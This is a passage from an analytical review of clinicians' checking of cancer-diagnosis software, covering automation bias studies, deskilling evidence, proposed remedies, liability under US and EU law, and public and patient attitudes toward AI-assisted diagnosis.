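Clinicians also get little practice at catching errors when the software rarely makes them. In the earlier screening example, about one all-clear in 1,300 was wrong. A radiologist who checks 50 all-clears a day would see a cancer the software had missed about once every five working weeks, and might not recognise it.

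Managers and colleagues may also blame a clinician more for wrongly overruling the software than for wrongly accepting its result. If a clinician overrules a correct alarm, the record shows that they dismissed it, whereas a clinician who accepts a wrong result can at least cite the software's result in their defence. If so, accepting a result is safer for the clinician even when overruling it would be better for the patient.

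### Automation bias and reasonable trust

Automation bias occurs when a clinician accepts a wrong result from the software that they would have rejected, or not reached, without it. Researchers can count these cases, but the count includes some that a sensible clinician could not have avoided.

In the earlier example, where the clinician is right in 80% of cases and the software in 90%, the software was right in 180 of their 260 disagreements. A clinician who knows nothing else about the case does best by following the software. Doing so in all 260 disagreements would correct 180 of the clinician's errors and introduce 80 new ones.

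Trust in the software becomes a problem when it no longer depends on the evidence. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the software missed the cancer. They also looked less at those cases. A radiologist may examine a shadow and decide that the software is probably right, but accepting its result without looking at the shadow provides no check.

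### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this estimate because a molecular test can give a false negative if the sample has too few tumour cells. The participants first worked unaided, then repeated the task two weeks later with the software's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images.

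An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test, as the true value. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), a participant who had been right alone was wrong with the software, and in 29 the reverse happened. Participants therefore made slightly fewer correct estimates with the software, even though their average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12.

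As in the LitePath study, the software may not have caused all of these changes, since a pathologist's unaided estimate can move from 23% to 27% in two weeks.

Participants went wrong in this way equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 estimates in each condition. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases chance could explain the gap. There is better evidence that they relied more on the software with the countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017).

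Rosbach and colleagues also estimated how participants combined the two opinions. Leaving out a constant term, the result was:

Final estimate = 0.55 × own estimate + 0.44 × software's estimate

A pathologist whose own estimate is 20% and who sees 40% on the screen would therefore settle at about 29%, above the threshold. Giving similar weight to two independent opinions of similar quality is sensible, so a weight of 0.44 does not by itself prove bias. Participants also moved towards the software, though less strongly, when its estimate was worse than their own, which is more worrying. More experienced participants relied on the software less, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a clinician's confidence does not show that the check is working.

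The software tested in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was wrong far less often. Eight pathologists read 658 lung cases with and without it, four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% alone and 91.7% with the software. Its prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the software's error in 93 of these and was correct in 26.

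In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong unaided. In the other 12, or 0.2% of all readings, a pathologist who had been right unaided adopted the software's error. This figure is low mainly because the software was so rarely wrong. Pathologists can have been right unaided in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so when they were right and the software was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer at least 31% of the time (12 of 39). This rate is uncertain because the 120 readings may come from as few as 15 cases, each read by all eight pathologists.

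In about four-fifths of the assisted readings that these pathologists got wrong, they had not followed a correct prediction on the screen.

Experience offers some protection, but a 2023 experiment suggests that it is limited. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category suggested by a purported AI system. BI-RADS is the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

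| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly alone.

### Why the rates are not comparable

The share of all readings in which software misleads a clinician is the product of three numbers: how often the software is wrong, how often the clinician would have been right in those cases, and how often the clinician then gives way. In the lung experiment, taking 39 as the number of readings that had been right unaided, this gives:

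(120 / 5,264) × (39 / 120) × (12 / 39) = 0.2%

The published rates use different parts of this product.

| Experiment | Rate | Share of what | How often the software was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 7% switched to the error | All assisted estimates | Substantial errors on about half of the images |
| Guo and colleagues | 0.2% switched to the error | All assisted readings | 2.3% |
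| Guo and colleagues | 77.5% matched the error | Readings with a wrong prediction, including those also wrong unaided | 2.3% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 54.5–80.2% rated incorrectly | Mammograms with a wrong suggestion | 30%, by design |

Rosbach and colleagues point out that their 7% is close to the 6–11% found in other medical fields. The similarity means little unless the software in those studies was wrong about equally often. A hospital that wants to know how well its check works should look at cases where the software was wrong and the clinician would have been right, and measure how often the clinician gave way. The rate over all readings can fall because the software has improved, even while clinicians check it less.

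### Deskilling

Clinicians who regularly work with software may also lose some of their ability to work without it. This would weaken the check, because a pathologist who can no longer judge a slide alone cannot tell when the software is wrong.

The best-known evidence concerns detection. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-finding software in late 2021. After its introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the software was switched on. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

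| Period | Software | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without the software fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The study's design is too weak to settle whether deskilling occurred, although a comment in the same journal called the result the first real-world clinical evidence of it, as Healthcare in Europe (2025) reports. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, so the later patients may have differed in unrecorded ways. For more than a third of patients, the investigators did not know the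 reason for the examination. The fall was also largest at the two centres that started with the highest rates, which would happen if those rates had been high partly by chance.

In examinations with the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before the software was introduced, though chance could explain the difference. Such software usually increases detection, so something besides lost skill may have reduced it in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit, because endoscopists in the comparison groups were already doing worse without it.

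Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill practised for an average of 27 years. The endoscopists may instead have searched less actively on days without the software, in which case they might recover quickly. They found advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, no less often than before, although the numbers were small.

In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that endoscopists may have shifted their attention to other parts of the work, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which lesions matter. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that staff need when the software is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied to this and other letters, describing their study as hypothesis-generating and calling for trials. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*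 presents a separate colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a reassuring signal. The evidence is therefore mixed even for finding polyps, and it may not carry over to grading a tumour on a slide.

### Is the review only symbolic?

Some critics think hospitals and regulators expect too much of individual clinicians. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) summarises law professor Nicholson Price's argument that oversight relies too heavily on a clinician reviewing each recommendation.

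Abulibdeh and colleagues went further in a *Lancet* viewpoint of June 2026. According to the abstract that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) reproduces in *Who's really in the loop?*, they see human review "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They argue that clinicians work under constraints that leave no room to question the software properly, and that software can spread existing inequalities much more widely than any one doctor can. They also argue that a single reviewer cannot see harms that fall on particular groups of patients. A dermatologist who reviews one lesion at a time, for example, cannot notice that a classifier misses more melanomas on dark skin. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating the software's output as one contribution to a discussion, giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and moving responsibility from clinicians to institutions.

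The point about groups is hard to answer, because only pooled results can reveal such a pattern. But "symbolic" is too strong a word for the review of individual cases. The lung pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of the 120 readings where the software was wrong, and the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted nearly half of the false suggestions. These checks gave some protection, though much less than the phrase "clinician in the loop" implies.

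In a comment in *npj Digital Medicine*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen are more hopeful about human review. They agree that a clinician's presence does not amount to oversight, but argue that review can protect patients under four conditions. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists these as the clinician's knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and practical ability to intervene. For a pathologist, that could mean knowing which rare tumours were missing from the classifier's training data, having time to go back to the slide, being free to report a different grade, and being able to order another stain before the report goes out.

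*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* says that clinicians must be able to carry on safely when the system is unavailable, so they need to keep their unaided skills. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* says institutions should specify who reviews each decision, when, with what information and how they record it. Clinicians also seem to value being able to challenge results. In *Rethinking the Role of AI with Physicians in Oncology*, Verma, Mlynar and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven cancer-imaging specialists and found that their trust depended more on their experience of contesting the AI's output than on their general attitude to AI.

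The four conditions are a useful checklist, but meeting some of them does not guarantee a good review. Rosbach's participants were free to reject every estimate and had no time limit for half of the images, yet the software misled them as often on those images as on the timed ones. Even a doctor who knows the system well cannot check an individual patient's prognostic score from a tool such as ArteraAI.

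### Remedies and the evidence for them

A good remedy makes clinicians reject more wrong results without making them reject many more right ones. In the lung experiment, 477 readings changed from wrong to right with the software, while 12 changed from the right answer to the software's wrong one. A procedure that made the pathologists half as willing to change their minds would have prevented about six of those errors, but also about 240 corrections. With less accurate software, the same procedure might do more good than harm.

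Clinicians who record a diagnosis before they see the software's cannot anchor on its answer, and they keep practising unaided. Budzyń and colleagues mention behavioural research suggesting that "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, might help. Pathologists in the English prostate study worked this way, though one hospital soon stopped because it took too long. The study did not compare this order with showing the result from the start, so it does not show whether recording a diagnosis first reduced automation bias. The method suits biopsies that are hard to grade better than a long list of plainly benign ones.

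**Showing uncertainty.** Dratsch suggests displaying the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA. A probability helps only if it is lower when the software is likely to be wrong. In the University College London brain tumour study, the software's confidence was at its maximum in every case it got wrong alone, so displaying it would have reassured radiologists when the software was wrong. Explanations can have the same effect. Rosbach and colleagues showed participants the cells that the software had detected and examples of its reasoning, and they acknowledge that this may have increased trust in its estimates.

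**Planted test cases.** Hospitals that train clinicians on practice cases with wrong software results can also use those cases as a test. They mix them with cases where the software is correct and count how many errors each clinician catches. Such a test can reveal large differences between groups, as the mammography experiment shows, but it is less precise for individuals. If a pathologist catches 21 of 30 planted errors (70%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 85%. Clinicians who know that the list contains errors will probably also check it more carefully than their ordinary work. The test is therefore more useful for training and for comparing departments or software displays than for ranking individual clinicians.

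The countdown experiment modestly supports protecting reading time. Participants relied more on the software when hurried, but they did not switch to its errors more often. A 10-second timer is also a poor imitation of a day with too many cases. In the lung experiment, the median reading time fell from 95 to 76 seconds with the software. The practical risk is that managers fill those 19 seconds with extra cases, which would leave pathologists no more time for the results they doubt.

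Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the software switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it, but they did not test either proposal. The Polish study gives some reason for caution. After the software was introduced, the endoscopists still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, so if the fall in detection was real, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Sessions with feedback on missed lesions might do better than simply turning the software off. Audits of individuals would also take a long time. Each endoscopist did about 34 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, and a fall from 28% to 22% would mean about two fewer patients with an adenoma, which could easily happen by chance.

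**Reviewing fewer cases.** Clinicians may check more carefully if they see only the cases in which their review is likely to matter. Suppose software is wrong in 2% of cases overall, but in only 0.5% of the four-fifths of cases where it is most confident. If clinicians reviewed only the remaining fifth, about one case in 12 would contain an error, compared with one in 50 if they reviewed every case. But a fifth of all errors would then reach patients without review.

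Guo and colleagues estimated the effect of a milder version, in which one pathologist still signs every report but a confident "malignant" result from the software removes the need for a second. This would have spared 68.8% of 250 biopsies and 83.0% of 271 frozen sections a second review. All of those biopsies were malignant, as were all but about two of those frozen sections. The researchers set the required accuracy in advance but chose the score cut-offs using these same patients, so the error rate would probably be somewhat higher in new patients. Even with no errors in 172 biopsies, the true error rate could be nearly 2%.

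*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* discusses a prostate MRI system that clears some scans and sends uncertain ones for manual review. Staff must also be able to send any other case to a radiologist, for instance if the image is poor. That safeguard works only if someone looks at the image. If the system wrongly clears a good-quality image with high confidence, only an audit of cleared scans would catch the error.

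## Who is responsible for an error, and what patients are told

When a cancer is missed despite the clinician's check, the patient may seek compensation from the clinician, the hospital or the software's maker. Who has to pay depends on what each did and on the country's law.

Suppose a GP urgently refers a woman with a mole that is in fact a melanoma. The hospital photographs it, a classifier assesses it, and she is given the all-clear. A year later the cancer has spread.

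### One missed melanoma in four versions

To succeed in a negligence claim, the woman would have to show that someone owed her a duty of care, that they breached it and that the breach caused her injury. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, describe this framework as common to the United States and Germany. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence and can also be negligent itself, for instance by ignoring signs that the software has become less accurate.

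She could also claim against the maker under product liability law, which covers harm from defective products. In the EU, she would not have to prove that the maker was careless.

| What happened | Dermatologist | Hospital | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software flagged the mole, but the dermatologist overruled it | Negligent if a careful dermatologist would not have dismissed the mole | Answers for the dermatologist, and for its own failings, such as allowing too little time | Unlikely to be liable, because the result was right |
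| The software cleared the mole, and the dermatologist relied on it | Negligent if a careful dermatologist would have noticed the error | Answers for the dermatologist, and for using the software on unsuitable patients | Liable if a defect caused the miss |
| The software and the dermatologist each judged the mole harmless | Has a good defence if other careful dermatologists would have missed it too | Has the same defence, unless it made mistakes of its own | Liable if a defect contributed to the miss |
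| The software cleared the mole, and no clinician looked | No reviewing dermatologist to sue | Negligent if it should not have relied on the software alone | Liable if a defect caused the miss |

Missing a cancer is not in itself negligent. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* distinguishes understandable misses from negligent ones, but warns that jurors struggle to accept the difference once someone has shown them the abnormality. A dermatologist who overruled the software's correct alarm has the hardest case to defend, because the alarm was a reason to look again.

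If the dermatologist agreed with the software's wrong all-clear, it may be impossible to tell afterwards whether they relied on it or reached the same answer alone. A record of the dermatologist's opinion before seeing the result would settle this. If the hospital discharges patients only when the software and the dermatologist agree, a correct result would have kept the woman on the urgent pathway. That weakens any argument by the maker that its error made no difference because the dermatologist would have cleared her anyway.

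One miss does not prove that the software is defective either. A classifier with a stated sensitivity of 95% misses one melanoma in 20 even when it works as described. The woman would have a stronger claim if the installed version missed far more than that, or if the maker knew of a weakness and left it out of the instructions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* adds that the cause of an error is harder to establish when nobody can see how the software reached its result.

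If no clinician looked, the woman's claim would focus on the hospital's procedures and the software. DERM's intended use, for example, excludes moles on the soles of the feet. A hospital that let DERM discharge a patient with such a mole would struggle to blame the maker.

*The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2020) reports that most of the radiology claims in a UK review concerned a missed or delayed tumour diagnosis. The paper also found that courts were reluctant to hold developers liable, which left the clinician who made the final decision exposed to claims.

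Lawyers can use professional guidance as evidence of what a careful hospital would do, although it does not decide a claim. The British and American radiology colleges both recommend local testing and monitoring, so a hospital that did neither would be harder to defend.

### What mock jurors decided

Most American malpractice claims settle privately and the rest can take years, so researchers test public opinion with invented cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues recruited more than 1,300 people to act as jurors. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. Some participants read a version without AI, and the others read one of four versions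 with it.

Participants were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing the bleeding if the AI had missed it too than if the AI had found it. They were also more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates. Bernstein warned that missing something the AI had found could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed it without using AI.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports the team's next experiment, which tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. The 282 participants were given a case in which the AI correctly flagged a brain scan but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result.

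When the radiologist made a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (75%) found that they had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist made two readings, 74 of 140 (53%) did, a difference of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes participants as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but by these figures they were 41% more likely.

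The radiologist who read the scan twice was wrong both times, and the patient suffered the same injury, so participants were judging the care taken as well as the result. The experiment does not show whether they gave credit for the extra reading or for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. It also used written summaries, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case together.

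These experiments suggest that a clinician has a legal reason to accept the software's alarms. A patient may sue over a cancer that the software flagged and the clinician dismissed, but hardly anyone sues because a clinician dismissed a false alarm. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State Health News that the result for patients is anxiety and further tests. In the earlier screening example, a radiologist who accepted every alarm to avoid being sued would recall about 37 healthy women for each woman with cancer.

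### When the software recommends a treatment

Disagreeing with AI also counted against doctors in experiments on treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and whose patient was then harmed. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on experts they appoint. The case concerned the dose of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table shows the Americans' average ratings.

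| Dose the doctor gave | The AI recommended it | The AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The rating rose by 0.42 points when the AI supported the dose given, whichever dose it was, and by 0.29 points when the dose was standard, whatever the AI had recommended. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting its advice brought only the first increase and rejecting it brought only the second, which helps to explain why participants saw little difference between the two.

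The 248 German doctors were more lenient overall, but they too rated rejecting a standard recommendation (5.31) lower than accepting it (6.03). They worked at university hospitals and may have had less experience of malpractice cases than the experts courts usually appoint. All the averages were above the midpoint of the scale, so even doctors who rejected the AI's advice generally received favourable ratings. The results may not apply to diagnosis, where a doctor usually has no standard answer to rely on.

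### The EU's new product liability law

Claims against software makers will soon become easier in the EU, because the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), classes software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive, whose definition of a product does not mention software.

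The woman with melanoma would still have to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. But a court would presume a defect if the maker failed to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. A court could also presume a defect or a causal link if she showed that it was likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. The maker could challenge any of these presumptions.

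If a software defect and a dermatologist's negligence both caused a patient's injury, she could recover full compensation from the maker. National law would determine whether the maker could reclaim part of it from the hospital. The maker cannot limit its liability to her by contract, so it could not escape a claim merely by telling clinicians to check every result. A court would consider those instructions when deciding whether the software was defective, but also how people could be expected to use the software. Her lawyers might argue that makers should expect clinicians to trust it too readily.

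Makers also remain liable for defects that arise after sale from software updates under their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. This could matter if, for example, a scanner upgrade made a classifier unsafe and the maker should have dealt with the change.

The directive does not make a hospital liable simply for using a defective product, though the hospital can still be liable for negligence. A hospital can count as a manufacturer if it develops its own classifier or substantially modifies a bought product without the maker's agreement.

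Under the directive, patients have three years to start a claim from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The longer limit could help a man whose prostate cancer spread many years after a wrong result. The directive does not apply in Great Britain.

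### What the AI Act asks of hospitals

EU device law places most duties on makers, but the AI Act adds some for the organisations that use the software, as *The AI Act*, an article in a radiology journal, explains. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital using high-risk AI must:

- follow the maker's instructions
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
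- make sure that any input data it controls are suitable
- monitor the software, and suspend it and notify the maker and the authorities if it may present a risk
- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the software's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them.

A hospital would struggle to meet the second duty if it gave pathologists no time to examine slides or no authority to overrule the software. Six months of logs may not be enough for a cancer claim, because an interval cancer can appear two years after the mammogram. A hospital therefore has good reason to keep results and version numbers for longer.

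These duties start on 2 August 2028 for medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exempts systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. Hospitals must already support their staff in learning about AI, though the same regulation softened this duty.

Industry groups wanted medical devices to follow device law alone. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the EU rejected this in the 2026 agreement, though the Commission's proposed reform of device law could still change that outcome.

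### Should the clinician carry the responsibility?

One side of the ethical dispute holds that a named clinician should remain responsible for every diagnosis. The patient then knows who made the decision and can ask for an explanation, and the clinician has a strong reason to check the software. If responsibility were shared among the hospital, the software maker and several suppliers, each could blame the others.

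Critics object that holding the clinician responsible means blaming them for a system they did not choose and cannot inspect. Abulibdeh and colleagues, for example, would make institutions responsible instead.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a careful clinician could have caught the error. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists correctly rated fewer than half of the images that came with false suggestions. If most competent radiologists would miss the same error, punishing the one who read the scan does little to prevent it from happening again. The hospital can change the workload or stop using the software, and the maker can correct the software. But a clinician who had time to examine a scan showing an obvious cancer, and accepted an all-clear without looking, should still be held responsible.

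A recognised procedure for disagreeing with the software would be fairer to clinicians. The hospital's written protocol for disagreements could be that procedure if it also required clinicians to record an opinion before seeing the software's result. A court could then judge how carefully the clinician acted as well as the outcome.

The mock-juror experiment gives this proposal some support, though more than half of participants still blamed the radiologist who had read the scan twice. The procedure also takes time, as the English prostate study showed. If a hospital adopted the procedure without enough staff to follow it, a patient's lawyers could use that as evidence against the hospital.

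### Disclosure, refusal and consent

Texas's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, requires clinicians to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis and to review all records created with AI. A program that discharged patients without a clinician's review would seem to conflict with the review requirement. The state can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one.

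Since 1 January 2026, a separate Texas law, House Bill 149 (Texas Legislature, 2025), has required that patients receive the disclosure by the day the service or treatment begins or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. The American Medical Association reports that Utah has also passed a law on AI in clinical care. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to inform people about some uses of high-risk AI, but this duty does not cover AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device.

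The Texas diagnostic law does not give patients a right to refuse the software. Patients can generally decline a test, but that does not entitle them to the same test without AI. A hospital can easily leave the software out if a pathologist consults it after reading a slide, but if it has replaced a second reader, the hospital needs another person to read the images.

In the Swedish screening trial, women learned about the study from their screening invitations and were randomised unless they opted out. Asking more than 100,000 women for individual consent would have been slow, and a radiologist still read every mammogram. For DERM, NHS England advises obtaining informed consent. To give it, patients need to know that a dermatologist might not see their photographs, how often DERM misses cancer and how to get a dermatologist's opinion instead.

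## Why people object less to this use of AI

People in the UK rate AI that assesses scans for cancer more highly than most other uses of AI, though many also worry about it. The clinician's presence is only one possible reason for the high rating.

### What the public surveys found

The broadest evidence comes from *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents that the Ada Lovelace Institute carried out with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024. Participants rated how beneficial and how concerning they found each of eight uses of AI. The researchers subtracted each person's concern rating from their benefit rating, so an average above zero means people generally saw more benefit than cause for concern.

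| Use of AI | Saw it as beneficial | Net score | Most common specific worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk from a scan | 86% | 1.34 | Doctors would rely on it too heavily (64%) |
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 1.17 | Police would rely on it too heavily (57%) |
| General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT | 63% | 0.38 | Users would lose problem-solving skills (66%) |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | −0.07 | Patients would miss human contact (82%) |
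| Mental health chatbots | 36% | −0.56 | Users would become isolated (68%) |
| Assessing claims for welfare benefits | 47% | Below zero | Officers would rely on it too heavily (60%) |
| Driverless cars | 45% | Below zero | The cars would be unreliable (69%) |

The eighth use, assessing whether someone will repay a loan, also scored above zero.

Cancer scans scored highest, but the other two health-related uses scored below zero, so people do not approve of every use of AI in medicine. The score for cancer scans had also fallen from 1.58 two years earlier. The first survey left out Northern Ireland and drew its sample differently, so the researchers treat such changes as indications of a trend.

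Americans also distinguish between medical AI in general and a particular cancer test. In December 2025, ecancer reported on two nationally representative US surveys. In one, only 17% of respondents trusted AI as much as a human expert to diagnose health problems. In the other, people read about software that looks for precancerous changes in images of the cervix, then rated five reactions to it. They rated its potential highest and their fear of it lowest.

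These answers are compatible, because someone can find a test promising and still trust a doctor more. They may also be out of date. Only 21% of respondents had used ChatGPT, whereas 40% of people in the UK survey had used a similar chatbot by late 2024, so researchers may have run the American survey well before the results appeared.

The UK survey cannot show how much the doctor's presence contributed to the high score for cancer scans. Participants probably assumed a doctor would be involved, since one of the worries they could select was that doctors would rely too much on the software. But nobody rated a version without a doctor, so the score might instead reflect the hope of finding cancer early.

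### Does the clinician make the difference?

In *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology*, Lewis, Groarke and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,518 UK adults about different arrangements. They did so in November 2022, just before ChatGPT began to attract wide media coverage. The table shows how many people supported each arrangement for diagnosing cancer and for identifying biomarkers, the biological signs that help doctors choose a treatment.

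| Who makes the diagnosis | Supported it for cancer | Supported it for biomarkers |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 24% | 37% |
| Pathologist with AI | 97% | 97% |
| Pathologist alone | 58% | 62% |

Adding a pathologist to the AI raised support for a cancer diagnosis by 73 percentage points, and adding AI to the pathologist raised it by 39 points. Many respondents therefore wanted the software involved rather than merely tolerating it.

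However, the same people rated all three arrangements, and "with the assistance of AI" may have sounded like getting two opinions with no drawback. The question did not mention that the software might mislead the pathologist. About 65% of respondents were graduates, and all belonged to a paid online survey panel, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole population.

Experiments provide stronger evidence, because researchers can change only the clinician's role. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, reported ten experiments on conditions ranging from stress to skin cancer. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes one in which the researchers offered people a free stress diagnosis. Enrolment was 40% when a clinician would make the diagnosis and 26% when a computer would, although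 participants read that both were equally accurate.

Much of this reluctance came from a fear that software would overlook what was unique about the patient, which the researchers call "uniqueness neglect". People who considered themselves more unusual were more reluctant. The reluctance disappeared when the software only supported a human's decision, but also when the researchers presented the software's care as personalised or when participants were considering care for someone else.

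The Ada Lovelace Institute's survey did not include a failure to consider individual circumstances in its list of possible worries about cancer scans, so it could not detect this fear. The list for loans and welfare benefits did include it, and about 60% of participants selected it.

### When the software is more accurate

People may also accept software without a clinician if they believe it is better. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined three of the ten experiments. Participants had compared a human provider with an AI that no human oversaw, on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the AI. For skin cancer screening, participants on average preferred the AI, with a mean rating of 4.64 when it was slightly more accurate than the human and 5.97 when it was much more accurate.

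Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) agreed in their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, that enough extra accuracy can outweigh the reluctance, but argued that participants gave an AI less credit than a human for the same advantage. In another of their experiments, participants chose among human and AI providers that differed in accuracy and price. Whether the provider was human mattered slightly more than accuracy, and price mattered much less. But accuracy varied only from 81% to 87%, and a larger gap might have made it matter most.

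A clinician's involvement does not always reassure people. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment by Chen and Cui with 1,762 American adults. Every participant read about a doctor, but those told that the doctor used AI trusted the doctor less and were less inclined to seek care. Trust was lowest when the doctor used AI extensively.

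This result seems to conflict with the British pathology survey, in which adding AI raised support. The methods may explain part of the difference, because British respondents could compare the arrangements, while each American read only one description. Patients may also take a doctor's use of AI as a sign of less skill or attention, and worry less about this with a pathologist, whom they rarely meet. Neither study tested that explanation.

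### What patients prefer

In studies, patients mostly prefer a doctor who uses AI. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (Hilbers, Nekain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies with 2,114 cancer patients. In the nine studies that compared a doctor, AI and a combination of the two, most patients preferred the combination. In one melanoma study, 166 of 199 people (83%) preferred AI-assisted screening to screening by a doctor or AI alone. Some patients would trust AI alone, particularly if it were more accurate.

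Several of these studies found that patients trusted the software because their doctor endorsed it. The patients may therefore have relied on the doctor's choice of software as much as on the doctor's check of each result. If so, a hospital could keep their trust even if its doctors started checking results carelessly.

Patients in many countries prefer to have a doctor in charge. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Patients generally supported AI but preferred doctors to lead decisions and wanted AI that could explain its results. The hospitals recruited patients who were easy to reach, so the sample doesn't represent the population of each country. *Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine* similarly found that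 heart patients in Germany, the Netherlands and the UK welcomed personal risk predictions but gave little support to letting algorithms decide.

In Australian discussion groups, even the most enthusiastic participants were uncomfortable with AI replacing a health worker's decisions. One of them, quoted in *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, described the ideal as "the AI checks the human, the human checks the AI".

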